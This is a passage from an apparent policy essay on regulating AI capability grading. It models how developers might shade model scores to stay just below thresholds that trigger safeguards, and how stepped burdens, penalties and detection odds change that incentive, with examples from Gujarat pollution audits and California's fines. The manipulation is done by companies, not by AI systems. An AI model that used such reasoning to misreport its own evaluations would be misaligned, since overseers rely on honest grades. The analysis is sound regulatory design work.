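Developers can fairly object that heavier consequences for crossing a line give them a stronger reason to stay below it. In the earlier model, a company moves AI models from up to 3 points above the line to below it if the penalty for a High grade is 9 units, and from up to 6 points above if the penalty is 36.

A regulator could instead split the burden into four steps of 9 units each, at scores of 45, 60, 75 and 90. The company would then lower any score that fell up to 3 points above a line, which covers 12 points of the scale instead of 6. If models were spread evenly across the scale, it would manipulate the scores of twice as many. But each manipulation would avoid only a quarter of the burden, so the total safeguards avoided would fall by half. Lower steps such as Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels could help in this way if they triggered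 some safeguards of their own.

Gujarat's regulator did something similar by reserving its harshest penalties for factories that greatly exceeded the limit. That may be why the dirtiest factories cut their pollution most once the audits became more accurate.

Penalties for false grades discourage manipulation, whereas burdens on high grades encourage it. How well a penalty deters depends on the chance of discovery. If a false grade saves a company 36 units and an assessor has a one in five chance of catching it, the penalty must exceed 180 units for the expected loss to outweigh the saving. If the assessor would always catch it, any penalty above 36 units is enough. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Delaying a flagship model would probably cost OpenAI far more, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent even if discovery is certain.
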